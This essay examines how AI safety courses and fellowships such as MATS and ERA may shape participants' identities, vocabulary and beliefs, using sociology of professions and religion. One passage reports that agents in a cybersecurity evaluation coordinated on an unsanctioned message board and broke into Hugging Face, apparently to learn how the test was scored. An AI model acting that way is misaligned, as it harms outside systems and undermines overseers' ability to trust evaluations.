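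Evidence is scarcest on fellows' beliefs about AI risk. MATS said in an older forum post that its managers' estimates of the time until advanced AI were "already fairly short", but this doesn't show that fellows came to share those estimates. Many fellows have probably heard the main arguments before they arrive. In the Harvard audience, people who already knew the arguments well changed their estimates only slightly. If fellows respond the same way, the fellowship may affect what they work on more than how worried they are.

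MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes how mentors rate fellows on "mission alignment", along with domain skill, research execution and knowledge of AI safety. The mission alignment score is a poor measure of what fellows believe. MATS found that the four scores tend to rise and fall together, and suspects a halo effect, in which mentors impressed with a fellow's work rate everything else about them highly. Fellows who know about the rating also have a reason to sound committed.

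MATS could study the question with fairly little extra work. It put 63 applicants on the waiting list after mentors had ranked them, and it already has their answers to the question about AI risks. It could ask them and the fellows to rank the risks again in the autumn. Mentors would have ranked the fellows somewhat higher, and some people on the waiting list would have joined other programs, but comparing the two groups would still reveal more than another survey of alumni.

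A mentor's group can also give fellows an identity. Turner and Cloud, who mentor together, call their group Team Shard. Anybody can buy a Team Shard shirt, but only members can get a colored one. The rule is a joke, but it also marks who belongs. One alumnus in the 2024 survey felt much more "in the alignment world" after MATS and expected to work harder as a result. Another felt they had no place in the AI safety community. In the same survey, 82 percent rated their peers as at least a significant part of the program's value, compared with 72 percent for mentorship. If fellows' outlook changes, other fellows may be as responsible for the change as mentors are.

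### The projects that newcomers meet

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collects the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had listed publicly, and labels them by research theme. Garg, who had been applying for places in such programs mostly without success, treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what newcomers should work on. On this view, the projects offered affect the field's future even if mentors never try to persuade anyone.

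MATS mostly backs empirical research. Of the 126 people who received offers in summer 2026, 107 had chosen the empirical track, 36 theory, 20 technical governance, and 17 policy and strategy. (People could choose more than one track.) Much of this reflects applicants' interests, since about three-quarters of all applicants had chosen the empirical track.

The mix of research areas has changed over time. After an earlier program, MATS planned to reduce the dominance of interpretability and to support mentors in AI governance. In autumn 2026 it offered tracks in biosecurity and in founding and field-building for the first time, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Fellows who arrived two years apart may therefore have different impressions of the field.

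A newcomer could easily mistake the list of projects for a list of approaches that work. An approach may have few mentors because it has failed, because its supporters have no time to supervise, or because it is hard to turn into a twelve-week project. Fellows who hear nothing about an approach are unlikely to find out which explanation is right.

### Moving between fellowships

Some people go through several programs, so one fellowship may select people for abilities they gained at another. Christopher Clay compiled the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships that could lead directly to a job for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, and found that 139 of them (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship. The table shows the four largest groups except Pivotal, and Talos Network, which had one of the highest rates of repeat participation.

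| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

About one in seven MATS fellows in the dataset had been through another fellowship. The true proportion is probably higher because Clay found people through LinkedIn, where they are less likely to list junior programs than prestigious ones. The dataset also includes people who were still in their fellowship and had not had time to do another. Clay estimated that about 80 percent of alumni still worked in AI safety, but described this as a quick judgment without a formal definition.

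### ERA's attempt to avoid a house view

ERA, then called the Existential Risk Alliance, tried to keep its fellows from feeling they had to agree with its staff. Its eight-week fellowship in Cambridge in summer 2023 covered nuclear war, biosecurity and climate change as well as AI. ERA's account, by Gideon Futerman and Nandini Shiralkar, describes a two-day opening workshop at which speakers openly disagreed about basic questions. Some speakers belonged to the effective altruism movement, which has funded and staffed much of the work on existential risk, and others were critical of the movement.

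Staff also wrote to fellows that ERA had no official line on most issues and didn't expect them to reach a particular set of conclusions. Staff asked fellows to tell them if they felt pressure to view the risks in a certain way, even if they couldn't say why. This is quite different from scoring applicants against a reference ranking of risks, as MATS did, but a program could do both, since MATS used its ranking to choose fellows and ERA was describing how it treated people it had already chosen.

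Fellows gave an average score of 8.4 out of 10 for knowledge gained and 7.1 for research skills. This suggests they felt they had learned more about existential risk than about how to study it, which fits their comments that ERA offered little training in particular methods. The scores cannot show whether fellows disagreed more freely than they would have elsewhere, because a fellow who had quietly adopted the majority's opinions could also feel they had learned a lot.

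Futerman and Shiralkar report frequent discussion among people with different views, and thought it was "very clear" that there was no orthodoxy. They were in the office, so they might well have noticed one. But people who share the prevailing view can't easily judge how hard it is to oppose, and ERA acknowledged in its own message that "such pressure can be felt by one person and not others". Private surveys at the beginning and end of the program would be better evidence of whether fellows' views had converged.

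An open program can still influence what people work on. Some ERA fellows said the opening workshop had affected their research questions, and others thought it might have if they had not already settled on a project. Futerman and Shiralkar also doubted that the culture would be easy to reproduce, because it depended partly on who the fellows and research managers were. ERA was still running in winter 2026, when its *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* listed people working on technical AI governance. But most of the people who had made the 2023 program feel open had been there for only one summer.

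## Which mechanisms plausibly carry over

Even a program that tries as hard as ERA did to avoid a house view puts newcomers among people who already do the work. The earlier cases suggest six ways this could change them. Newcomers might come to see themselves as members of the field, pick up its vocabulary, or take on a mentor's standards. They might make friends who share its concerns and lose touch with people who don't. They might also start doing the work before deciding whether they believe in it.

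Each mechanism seems to need particular conditions, and an evening course meets fewer of them than a summer program in Berkeley. The table gives a rough verdict for each mechanism, inferred from how the programs run and from scattered testimony.

| Mechanism | Introductory course | Residential fellowship | What it would mainly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity formation | Weak | Likely | Whether people see the work as theirs |
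| Shared vocabulary | Likely | Likely, but many arrive fluent | How people describe the problem |
| Mentorship | Weak | Likely | Choice of problem, standards of evidence |
| Bonds with peers | Possible | Likely | Motivation, staying in the field |
| Weaker outside ties | Unlikely | Possible | How often people hear disagreement |
| Action before belief | Possible for the undecided | Unlikely for AI risk, possible for research priorities | Views that people had not yet formed |

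### The closest existing study

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published what is probably the closest thing to a study of socialization in AI safety. According to a summary from Princeton CITP, the technology policy center where they worked, their main argument is that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (roughly, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority) have merged into an "AI safety epistemic community". By this they mean a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

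One study analyzed four areas of the AI safety community's activity: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Each might prepare someone for a fellowship. Forum posts teach the terms, career advisers suggest where to apply, forecasting exercises give practice in estimating probabilities, and prizes draw attention to the questions a funder wants answered. Because all of this can happen before a person applies to any program, some of what looks like selection in the admissions data may be earlier influence.

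Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who is interested in the ethics of technology and wants to meet like-minded people. The student joins a group that reads books such as *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers from the forums in their spare time. The researchers say this approximates a real path. But even in this example, the student sought out the group before it could influence them.

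The study describes a community's practices. It did not follow individuals over time or compare members with people who read the same forums and lost interest, so it can't show how much anyone changed. The researchers also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, such as people who work on present-day harms under the name of AI ethics. Those communities may bring in newcomers in similar ways.

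Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* has since cited this work to argue that the field's culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether the community is right about the risks.

### Six pairs of tactics

Research on how organizations bring in new employees offers a more systematic way to compare a course with a fellowship. In *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (1977), Van Maanen and Schein proposed that an organization's methods affect whether newcomers continue its existing practices or change them. Their 1979 version has six pairs of opposite tactics. The definitions below follow Hatmaker, Moyson and Raaphorst's *Organizational socialization* (2016), and the classifications are approximate.

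| Pair | What distinguishes the two | Introductory course | Residential fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Newcomers go through common experiences as a group, or learn singly | Collective | Both: one cohort, separate projects |
| Formal or informal | Newcomers learn apart from existing members, or among them | Formal | Mostly informal |
| Sequential or random | A set series of steps leads to the final role, or none does | Readings in order, but no set path to a job | Some milestones, but no set path to a job |
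| Fixed or variable | The steps have a timetable, or they have none | Fixed until the course ends | Fixed until the fellowship ends |
| Serial or disjunctive | Experienced members act as role models, or newcomers have none | Weakly serial | Strongly serial |
| Investiture or divestiture | The process confirms a newcomer's existing identity, or disconfirms it | Investiture | Investiture for most, divestiture for some career changers |

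Divestiture is the hardest of these to classify. A machine learning student who joins a fellowship hears that their skills are just what the field needs. Someone with more than 20 years in public health heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. According to *Divestiture in professional socialization*, a thesis about MBA students, researchers regard divestiture as fundamental to becoming a professional. If they are right, a course that people fit around their existing jobs should do little to turn them into AI safety professionals.

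Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, explains the theory's predictions in terms of anxiety. Newcomers who know exactly what an organization expects feel little anxiety, and they conform. Those who have no idea what it expects may feel so anxious that they either conform too or rebel. Those in between are secure enough to take risks. Collective, formal and serial tactics should therefore produce conformity, while investiture should leave people freer to try new things. The results of informal and individual training depend on who does it, and Epstein notes that newcomers who learn one at a time will still end up alike if their trainers are alike.

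To test this, Epstein interviewed 13 supervisors in the engineering group of a computer firm known for innovation. The practices they described matched six of seven predictions. The seventh pair, "tournament or contest", concerns whether a single failure rules a person out for good. MATS looks more like a contest, since repeat applicants do better than first-time ones. But the supervisors were describing their own methods, and Epstein did not measure whether the newcomers became innovative. The firm also looked for creative individualists when hiring, which Epstein says explains much of the similarity among its staff.

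*Socialization tactics*, by Ashforth and Saks, provides somewhat better evidence, from surveys of business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Graduates whose employers used more structured tactics reported changing their roles less and identifying more with the organization. They also reported less stress, so structure has benefits for newcomers. All of this was self-reported, and firms with structured programs may attract people who like structure.

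A fellowship should produce a more uniform outlook than a course, though mainly among fellows who share a mentor. Socialization tactics alone don't settle the comparison, because the course is more collective and more formal but the fellowship has much stronger role models. Duration probably matters more than either difference. A course takes 25 to 40 hours, and a twelve-week full-time fellowship takes about 480. Fellows also depend on their mentors, whereas course participants mostly don't depend on their facilitators. The course may give more people the same terms and the same outline of the argument without bringing them to agree.

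An invented example shows how researchers could miss views converging within a stream. Three fellows in one stream begin the summer putting the chance of catastrophe at 10, 30 and 50 percent, and three in another put it at 30, 50 and 70 percent. By August the first three say 25, 30 and 35 percent, and the others say 45, 50 and 55 percent. The average across all six is still 40 percent and the gap between the streams' averages is still 20 points, but the spread within each stream has fallen from 40 points to 10. A before-and-after survey would have to record who worked with whom to detect this change.

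### Trying out a professional self

Medical students felt more like doctors when patients treated them as doctors. Ibarra (1999), in *Provisional Selves*, studied how people manage before they feel like professionals. The study draws on interviews with 34 junior consultants and investment bankers who were moving from analysis to advising clients. They had to seem credible to clients, who were often older, well before they felt competent. Ibarra found that they tried out "provisional selves", temporary versions of the professional they might become.

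Of the 34, 31 described watching senior colleagues to see what worked. Many then experimented. Seven copied one senior person's style almost entirely, five combined parts of several people's styles, and nine insisted on being themselves; a few did more than one of these. They kept or dropped the new behavior depending on how it felt and how other people reacted. One consultant thought his own manner was too passive, so he copied a very direct senior colleague and came across to the client as arrogant. He decided to return to his normal style and modify it slightly.

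Behavior that someone adopts to fit a situation can become part of their identity, especially if others respond well. One banker realized he was already working at a higher level when people told him they had assumed he was a vice president.

A research fellowship provides similar conditions. Within a few weeks, fellows are eating lunch with established researchers, who may well ask when they expect AGI to arrive. A fellow with no settled view might borrow a mentor's answer and come to believe it after repeating it several times. The consultants and bankers Ibarra studied mostly borrowed manners, though, and people may not pick up forecasts as easily. In 2026, one man working in AI safety was bothered by how much he had adopted the gestures and speaking cadence of those around him. Ibarra describes this kind of imitation, but it isn't evidence about what he believed.

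The part-time course meets these conditions much less well. Participants mostly talk to other beginners, and nobody needs to mistake them for researchers.

Interviews with mid-career professionals in 2026 suggest that a lack of recognition can make it hard to keep trying to enter a field. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years in fields such as law, policy and operations, described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had attempted. One applicant tried out what Ibarra calls provisional selves, presenting the same experience differently depending on whether an organization seemed to care more about competence or shared values. But many candidates received little or no feedback, so they could not tell which version to keep. Seven of the people trying to enter the field reached a point where continuing no longer felt sustainable.

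Most of these people came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so they may have been unusually frustrated. Still, several had left stable jobs or spent hundreds of hours trying to join the field, which suggests they didn't lack conviction. They seem to have accepted the field's view of the problem without gaining a place in the field. A survey of people who work in AI safety would miss those who gave up, so it could make belief and identity look more closely connected than they are.

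Ibarra set out to develop a theory rather than test one, and had no comparison group. For AI safety fellowships, the obvious comparison group is accepted applicants who declined. If they were as likely as fellows to think of themselves as AI safety researchers a year later, the fellowship probably contributed little to that identity.

### "Alignment", "timelines" and "p(doom)"

Law professors taught students a way of speaking by building on answers that used it. AI safety programs don't grade people's speech, but applicants still have reasons to learn the community's vocabulary. In the 2026 interviews, five people involved in hiring described screening questions that favored familiarity with the community, including fluency in its vocabulary. Like legal terms, these words can make thinking more precise, mark people as insiders and make some objections harder to state.

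The term "alignment" lets people distinguish a system that can't do a task from one that competently does something nobody wanted. These failures need quite different remedies, and saying only that the AI "went wrong" doesn't identify which one occurred. Using the term also presupposes that there is something definite to align a system with. Someone whose main worry is that companies and the public want different things has to ask "aligned with whom?" before they can discuss that worry.

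People in AI safety also use "alignment" to describe one another. MATS mentors, for example, rate a fellow's "mission alignment". The term could become awkward to question because it describes both a safe machine and a trustworthy colleague. But the worry about unsafe machines does not depend on the word. Tech Policy Press quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines grew more capable, they might dominate people.

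"Timelines" are estimates of when some advanced form of AI will arrive. The term makes it easier to discuss decisions that depend on the date. If someone expects AGI in three years, a five-year PhD looks like a poor way to prepare for it. But the question "what are your timelines?" assumes a recognizable event with a date. Someone who expects a long series of gradual changes, or thinks AGI is too vague to forecast, has to dispute the question before answering it, and a newcomer might find it easier to name a year.

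"P(doom)" is a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. A number makes disagreement visible and lets people notice when they have changed their minds. It can also hide disagreement, because the answer combines a view about the technology with a view about what governments and companies will do. If D is a catastrophe, U is largely unimpeded development and R is restricted development, then

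P(D) = P(D | U) × P(U) + P(D | R) × P(R).

One person might think the risk is 40 percent without restrictions and zero with them, and that restrictions are as likely as not. Another might think it is 20 percent either way. Both have a p(doom) of 20 percent, but the first has a strong reason to campaign for restrictions and the second has none. "Doom" can also mean extinction to one person and a permanent loss of human control to another. The half-joking name also marks insiders, since a stranger might reasonably wonder whether people who use it are serious.

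The name "AI safety" raises a similar problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the way researchers and organizations in the field think and talk is in tension with a simple and appealing definition, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Work on discriminatory hiring software would qualify under that definition. But a newcomer who proposed it at a fellowship focused on catastrophe might learn from people's reactions that they used the term more narrowly, much as Wisconsin law students came to think that Ralph Nader's investigations weren't really legal work.

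At least one term, "inside view", is supposed to discourage conformity. It means what a person concludes from their own understanding, without deferring to others. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from 2023 and early 2024, asked people in the field to answer from their inside view as much as possible. The norm is healthy, though the request implies that people sometimes defer. The norm is also hard to follow, because an opinion someone took from a mentor two years ago may now feel like their own.

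People almost certainly learn this vocabulary, though perhaps not in the programs. If fellows use the terms as fluently and precisely in their first week as in their last, they probably learned them from forums and introductory courses. To find out whether the vocabulary affects belief, researchers could ask people to explain their views without these terms. Someone who can describe the problem clearly in ordinary language has probably learned more than the terms.

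### What mentors need in order to have influence

MATS promises fellows at least an hour a week with their mentor, so the two may spend only about 12 hours together in a summer, less than people spend on an introductory course. If mentors have a large influence, it probably comes more from choosing the research problem and writing the reference than from conversation.

A mentor's relationship with the junior person also seems to matter. Senior colleagues often told Ibarra's consultants and bankers to be more confident or aggressive. Whether they understood and acted on this advice appeared to depend on their bond with the person who gave it. One consultant felt a connection with a senior colleague who took the time to talk things through, and found the suggestions useful. Another got only general encouragement to keep building confidence and felt she was on her own. Fellows whose mentors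 are distant or busy may therefore change very little, even if they admire their mentors' papers.

Public administration research gives another reason for caution. Hatmaker and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Oberfield, which found that police officers' attitudes before they joined remained the strongest predictor of their attitudes months or years later, despite formal training and contact with veterans. This suggests that training often leaves the differences between people largely intact, although the police force could still have changed all the officers by the same amount.

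Motivation can also fall after people start a job. Hatmaker and colleagues report that new public employees tend to become less motivated by public service, probably because the job is not what they expected. The fall is smaller where colleagues consider public values important. A fellow who hoped to help prevent a catastrophe and then spends twelve weeks fixing code might be similarly disappointed, and a good mentor might prevent that disappointment. A survey would then show no change in the fellow's commitment even though the mentor had made a difference.

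MATS could use its matching records to test how much mentors influence fellows' opinions. Of the fellows who accepted an offer for summer 2026, 26 joined their second- or third-choice stream. If these fellows' views were closer to their actual mentor's than to their first-choice mentor's in August, but not in May, influence would be the likely explanation. If they still resembled their first choice in August, that would be evidence for selection. The comparison would be imperfect because a first-choice mentor may have turned a fellow down for thinking differently. With only 26 people, it could also detect only fairly large effects.

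### Friends inside and outside the field

In the religious movements, friendship and daily contact seemed to matter more than having weak ties to outsiders, which was important mainly in stigmatized groups. A residential fellowship provides daily contact. It doesn't require anyone to cut off their family, and spending three months away from home is common in many careers. Participants in a part-time course usually live at home and keep their jobs, so their outside ties should hardly change.

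Life after the fellowship may be more important. In parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, a person can work with AI safety people, share a house with them and see them at evening events. One person who spent the summer of 2026 at an office shared by many AI safety organizations felt that it had changed which career choices seemed reasonable, and was mostly glad. Professional ties can also narrow. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. By contrast, a researcher in a mixed university department regularly has to explain their work to colleagues who don't share its assumptions.

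The same person planned a project for autumn 2026 on how involvement in AI safety affects relationships with family, partners, old friends and former colleagues. The interviewers would talk to people who work in the field and, where possible, to those who knew them beforehand. The design is promising because converts' memories of their earlier lives proved unreliable. A sister or an old flatmate might remember opinions the person has forgotten. They could be wrong too, especially if they dislike the career change, but probably in different ways.

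The project plan also separates several judgments that outsiders might make. A father, for example, can accept that AI is dangerous and still think his daughter was foolish to drop out of university over it. If interviewers asked only whether he approved of her decision, they might wrongly conclude that he rejected the argument that AI is dangerous.

The organizer suspects a problem but would reconsider if the first ten interviews showed that most relationships were fine. That result would be some evidence against the idea that the field weakens outside ties, but people whose relationships have broken down may be less willing to put an interviewer in touch with their family.

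Close contact can also drive people away. One well-connected newcomer came to the Bay Area in 2026 fairly sure of making a major life change to work on AI safety, burned out quickly, and moved back toward a more conventional career. Having the subject come up at lunch, at home and at parties seems to have made things worse. In a small, self-selected survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving.

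MATS offers either housing or a housing stipend, which would allow a rough test of whether living together matters. If fellows in shared housing and fellows who live apart from the others change by the same amount, bonds formed outside working hours probably add little. Fellows who already live nearby would be more likely to take the stipend, so researchers would need to know how well connected each fellow was at the start.

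### Starting before deciding

Many of the anti-abortion activists Munson studied acted before they believed. This can happen only if the first step is small enough for undecided people to take. Fellowships don't offer such a step, and BlueDot Impact looks for people who are already acting on their concern for its longer courses.

Undecided people are more likely to turn up in a student reading group or BlueDot Impact's two-hour online course. They may also enter a prize competition, one of the four sites Ahmed and colleagues studied. A programmer could enter for the money, spend a month on an alignment problem and come to find it important. The work might have taught them something true about AI systems, or they might have wanted to feel that the month was well spent.

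In a narrower sense, fellows can also act before they believe. Many arrive convinced that AI is dangerous but unsure which research would help. They accept a project because a mentor offers it, learn the arguments for it as they work, and may leave thinking it addresses one of the field's most important problems. This resembles how Munson's newcomers learned the reasons their part of the movement gave for opposing abortion. The resemblance is superficial if fellows who joined a project for convenience still rate it no higher than other projects at the end of the summer.

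Prize competitions would allow a better test of whether doing safety work makes people more worried about AI risk, because organizers have a list of everyone who entered, including people who never came back. They could ask entrants for their views on AI risk at registration and again a year later. If undecided people who submitted work were no more worried by then than similar people who registered but submitted nothing, doing the work probably hadn't changed their minds.

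## Where the comparison breaks down

A summer AI safety program in Berkeley is much shorter than the training of doctors, lawyers and ministers, which takes years. AI safety programs also grant no license and teach forecasts that experts dispute, and most participants have already encountered the ideas online. Some of these differences make the programs less likely to change participants' outlook, but a few make them more likely to do so.

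### Short training and no license

American medical students spend four years in school and law students three, but even a MATS fellowship lasts only ten to twelve weeks. Even the faster changes in the older studies, such as the fall in law students' wellbeing, took most of a first year. This makes it less likely that the programs deeply change participants' values, but it is weaker evidence against other kinds of influence. Freedom Summer lasted one summer, and two decades later its volunteers were still more politically active than the no-shows, perhaps because of the friends they made there. Fellows who take a job in the field also stay among the same people for years, so the job may affect their outlook more than the fellowship did.

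Freidson argued in *Profession of Medicine* (1970) that a profession differs from other occupations in having won the right to control its own work. Doctors largely decide who may practice and what counts as good practice, and the state backs their decisions. Nobody needs a license to work on AI safety. A programmer can read the papers, post a result on LessWrong and call themselves a safety researcher, and no board can bar them from the field for doubting that AI is dangerous.

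Even without licensing, AI safety may have as much power over its members as medicine has, because a license also protects people who disagree. A surgeon who thinks the rest of the profession is wrong can usually say so and go on operating. A safety researcher has no license and depends on grants and references from a fairly small number of people. Between January 2024 and the publication of Transformer's article on the field's insularity, the funder Coefficient Giving put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI. A close-knit group of donors with similar views pays for many of the training programs, including MATS and ARENA.

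AI safety has no formal license, but it does have some informal gatekeeping. Writers who want to join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, must first earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. Such gatekeeping gives newcomers a reason to sound like insiders, so the lack of a formal license could produce more situational adjustment, although it also makes the field easier to leave.

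The sociologist Andrew Abbott studied how occupations compete for control of particular kinds of work in *The System of Professions* (1988). AI safety workers have not gained that control, because people still disagree about what work "AI safety" covers. Tech Policy Press compares a 2022 White House blueprint, which counted discrimination and bias among the harms that safe systems should avoid, with a California bill that was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial damage. An AI model could meet either standard and fail the other. New doctors seldom meet colleagues who disagree about what medicine is, but graduates of an AI safety program focused on catastrophe will probably have to work with people who use "safety" in the broader sense, which should make it harder for the graduates to keep a uniform outlook.

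### Ideas from the internet and forecasts in dispute

Few people practice medicine before medical school, but applicants to AI safety training programs may have spent years reading and commenting on the case for AI risk online before they first apply. According to Transformer, many of today's prominent researchers say that the online writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped them decide to join the field.

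This makes it less likely that the programs are the source of participants' views, but other people may still have influenced those views. An online forum has its own jokes, vocabulary and respected figures, and a reader can absorb its standards much as a medical student absorbs those of a ward.

The programs also differ in what they teach. Medical students learn a good deal of settled practice, and if they misread a scan, a later test will often show it. Seminary students learn a doctrine that their church has largely agreed on. AI safety courses teach forecasts about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and some well-informed people reject those forecasts. Participants can easily find these critics, so a course probably couldn't hide the disagreement for long.

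AI safety fellows lack feedback on their estimates of risk, which leaves more room for social influence than in fields where mistakes soon become obvious. If a mentor puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent, nothing that happens in a twelve-week project can show a fellow that the right figure was 3 percent. The fellow has to rely on arguments and on what other people think.

### News that reaches everyone

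Some events do provide evidence about the forecasts, and people inside and outside the programs learn of them at the same time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

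MATS's summer fellows were about halfway through their program at the time. If their estimates of AI risk rose between June and August, the news might explain the whole increase. In an invented example, the fellows' average estimate rises from 25 to 35 percent, while the average among people on the waiting list rises from 25 to 33 percent. Only 2 of the fellows' 10 points could then be an effect of the fellowship.

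Those two points might not come from anything a mentor taught, either. Fellows could have talked about the break-in over lunch and understood it better than people reading the headlines. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Someone who knows how developers test AI systems may find this either more or less worrying than theft. Training could therefore change how people interpret later news without changing their estimates at the time, and a survey on the last day would not detect that change.

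News can also change who applies. On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, reports that the post had more than a hundred million views within a day. Some people probably applied for an AI safety course because they had read it. If participants in October were more worried than those in July, the reason could be who applied rather than the course itself.

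### The comparison with religion

Critics often describe AI safety as a religion. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that academics were suspicious of the field, as you would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". The article's own, more specific criticism is that safety researchers, their funders and AI company staff in the Bay Area are often close friends or partners, so they may mistake their circle's opinion for the truth.

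A group of researchers warned that work on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals of its own, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who studied language in apes fifty years ago. They pointed out that most of the papers claiming to find scheming came from a small set of overlapping authors who were already convinced that very powerful AI might come soon. People with that belief may read too much into an ambiguous result. Peer review by outsiders would help to catch this, but many safety researchers don't publish in the usual machine learning venues. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked some of them why, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

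Duncan draws the religious parallel more directly. In December 2025, nearly five hundred people, including employees of AI organizations, gathered in a Berkeley music hall for a ceremony called Secular Solstice. The chandeliers went out one by one as the songs and readings moved from the distant past to the future. At the darkest point the organizer, Raymond Arnold, told the audience that he didn't think "we're gonna make it". Arnold helps to run LessWrong and has called himself a "village priest". As Duncan says, the evening offered fellowship, ritual and a shared story about humanity's place in the universe, as religions traditionally have.

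Arnold set out to supply what religions provide, and the ceremony is good evidence that some people in the community want it. The ceremony is weaker evidence about AI safety researchers in general, because nobody has counted how many attend or would find it embarrassing. Secular institutions use rituals too, and medical students hear at orientation that being a doctor is now part of their identity.

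Rao (2026) makes a criticism in *EA Safety* that is more relevant to training. Rao has had friends in the rationalist community, the online movement that grew up partly around Yudkowsky's writing, for nearly twenty years, and thinks its members are good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. For example, a person might hear a good counterargument and lower their estimated probability of catastrophe from 80 percent to 60, but find it much harder to consider that a single probability is the wrong way to think about the question, or that another moral tradition accounts for something their framework can't represent.

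One could look for this problem in a syllabus, which might assign ten readings on how likely a catastrophe is and none on whether such forecasts mean much. Rao's claim about the whole community is harder to test, because Rao defines the group as people "formed" by a recognizable set of ideas and methods. If people count as members because they hold those ideas, the members are bound to share them. Ahmed and colleagues partly avoided this difficulty by studying particular forums and competitions.

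### How far the replies go

Defenders of the field can point to how openly its members argue. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, nevertheless published the article on insularity and disclosed the connection. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) gives six arguments for the company's approach and then argues that it is deeply flawed. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that more than a hundred protesters, including Coxon, stood outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful ones. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

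These disagreements are serious, but religions have serious disagreements too. Students and professors at the evangelical seminary argued about ordaining women without doubting the Reformed tradition. Similarly, much of the argument about Anthropic is between people who agree that AI could be catastrophic but disagree about what to do.

Some of the disagreement is more basic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that people's opinion of the company depends partly on how hard they think AI safety is. Someone who thinks it mainly requires competent operations and people who care can be fairly hopeful about Anthropic, while someone who thinks it is much harder than that will expect things to go badly for everyone. These two people could attend the same fellowship and leave with very different estimates of the risk. Their open disagreement is therefore good evidence against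 a single doctrine about the size of the danger, but it doesn't answer Rao, because both people may still make their estimates within the same framework.

The critics don't agree with one another either. Duncan worries about the public influence of a subculture preoccupied with the end of the world. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the effective altruism movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Both criticisms could be right about different people, but then treating those people as a single group is misleading.

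Another reply is that people can easily leave. A participant can stop attending a course without explaining why, and Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested. This is good evidence against brainwashing, but it does little to distinguish the programs from religious groups, because most people who joined the Unification Church in Britain also left of their own accord. Leaving is harder for someone whose housemates and partner work in the field. Coxon also left his job without giving up his beliefs about AI, since he resigned because he feared it.

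The best reply may be that the programs can't be the only source of concern, because some people became worried without them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, came to fear an AI catastrophe late in their careers. No fellowship had selected or trained them. LeCun thinks these fears are misplaced, so expertise alone doesn't settle whether they are justified. Hinton's and Bengio's cases don't establish how many of this year's fellows would be worried without the programs, and friends or colleagues may have influenced the two men as well.

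### When a belief's origin matters

Even if AI safety did spread like a religion, its claims about AI could still be true. The philosopher Roger White's *You just believe that because* (2010) examines attempts to discredit a belief by explaining how someone came to hold it. White's first example is his belief that his friend Tom has a baby boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, usually a boy's name. The memory helps cause the belief and is also a good reason for it, so pointing out what caused a belief is not in itself a criticism.

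The challenge is stronger when the cause of a belief has no connection with the truth and the person has no other evidence. Suppose someone believed that Tom had a boy only because a colleague who invents stories about babies told them so. Once they learn that the colleague invents these stories, they should stop being confident.

Beliefs that people learn from a group may or may not be well founded. Most doctors learned that handwashing prevents infection, and their teachers would have marked them down for denying it. The belief is still well founded, because careful studies support it and medical schools would probably have stopped teaching it if the studies had turned out differently. So it helps to ask how likely the group would have been to believe a claim if it were false.

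Bayes' rule makes this more exact. Let C be the claim that advanced AI is very dangerous, and let B be the fact that a program's graduates believe it. For an outsider who learns only B,

P(C | B) / P(not C | B) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(B | C) / P(B | not C)].

If the graduates had a 90 percent chance of ending up with this belief whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the outsider learns nothing from their agreement. If the chance was 90 percent when the claim was true and 45 percent when it was false, the ratio is 2, and an outsider who began at 10 percent should move to about 18 percent. The same calculation applies whether the program persuades people or selects them, because a program that admitted only believers would produce believing graduates even if the claim were false.

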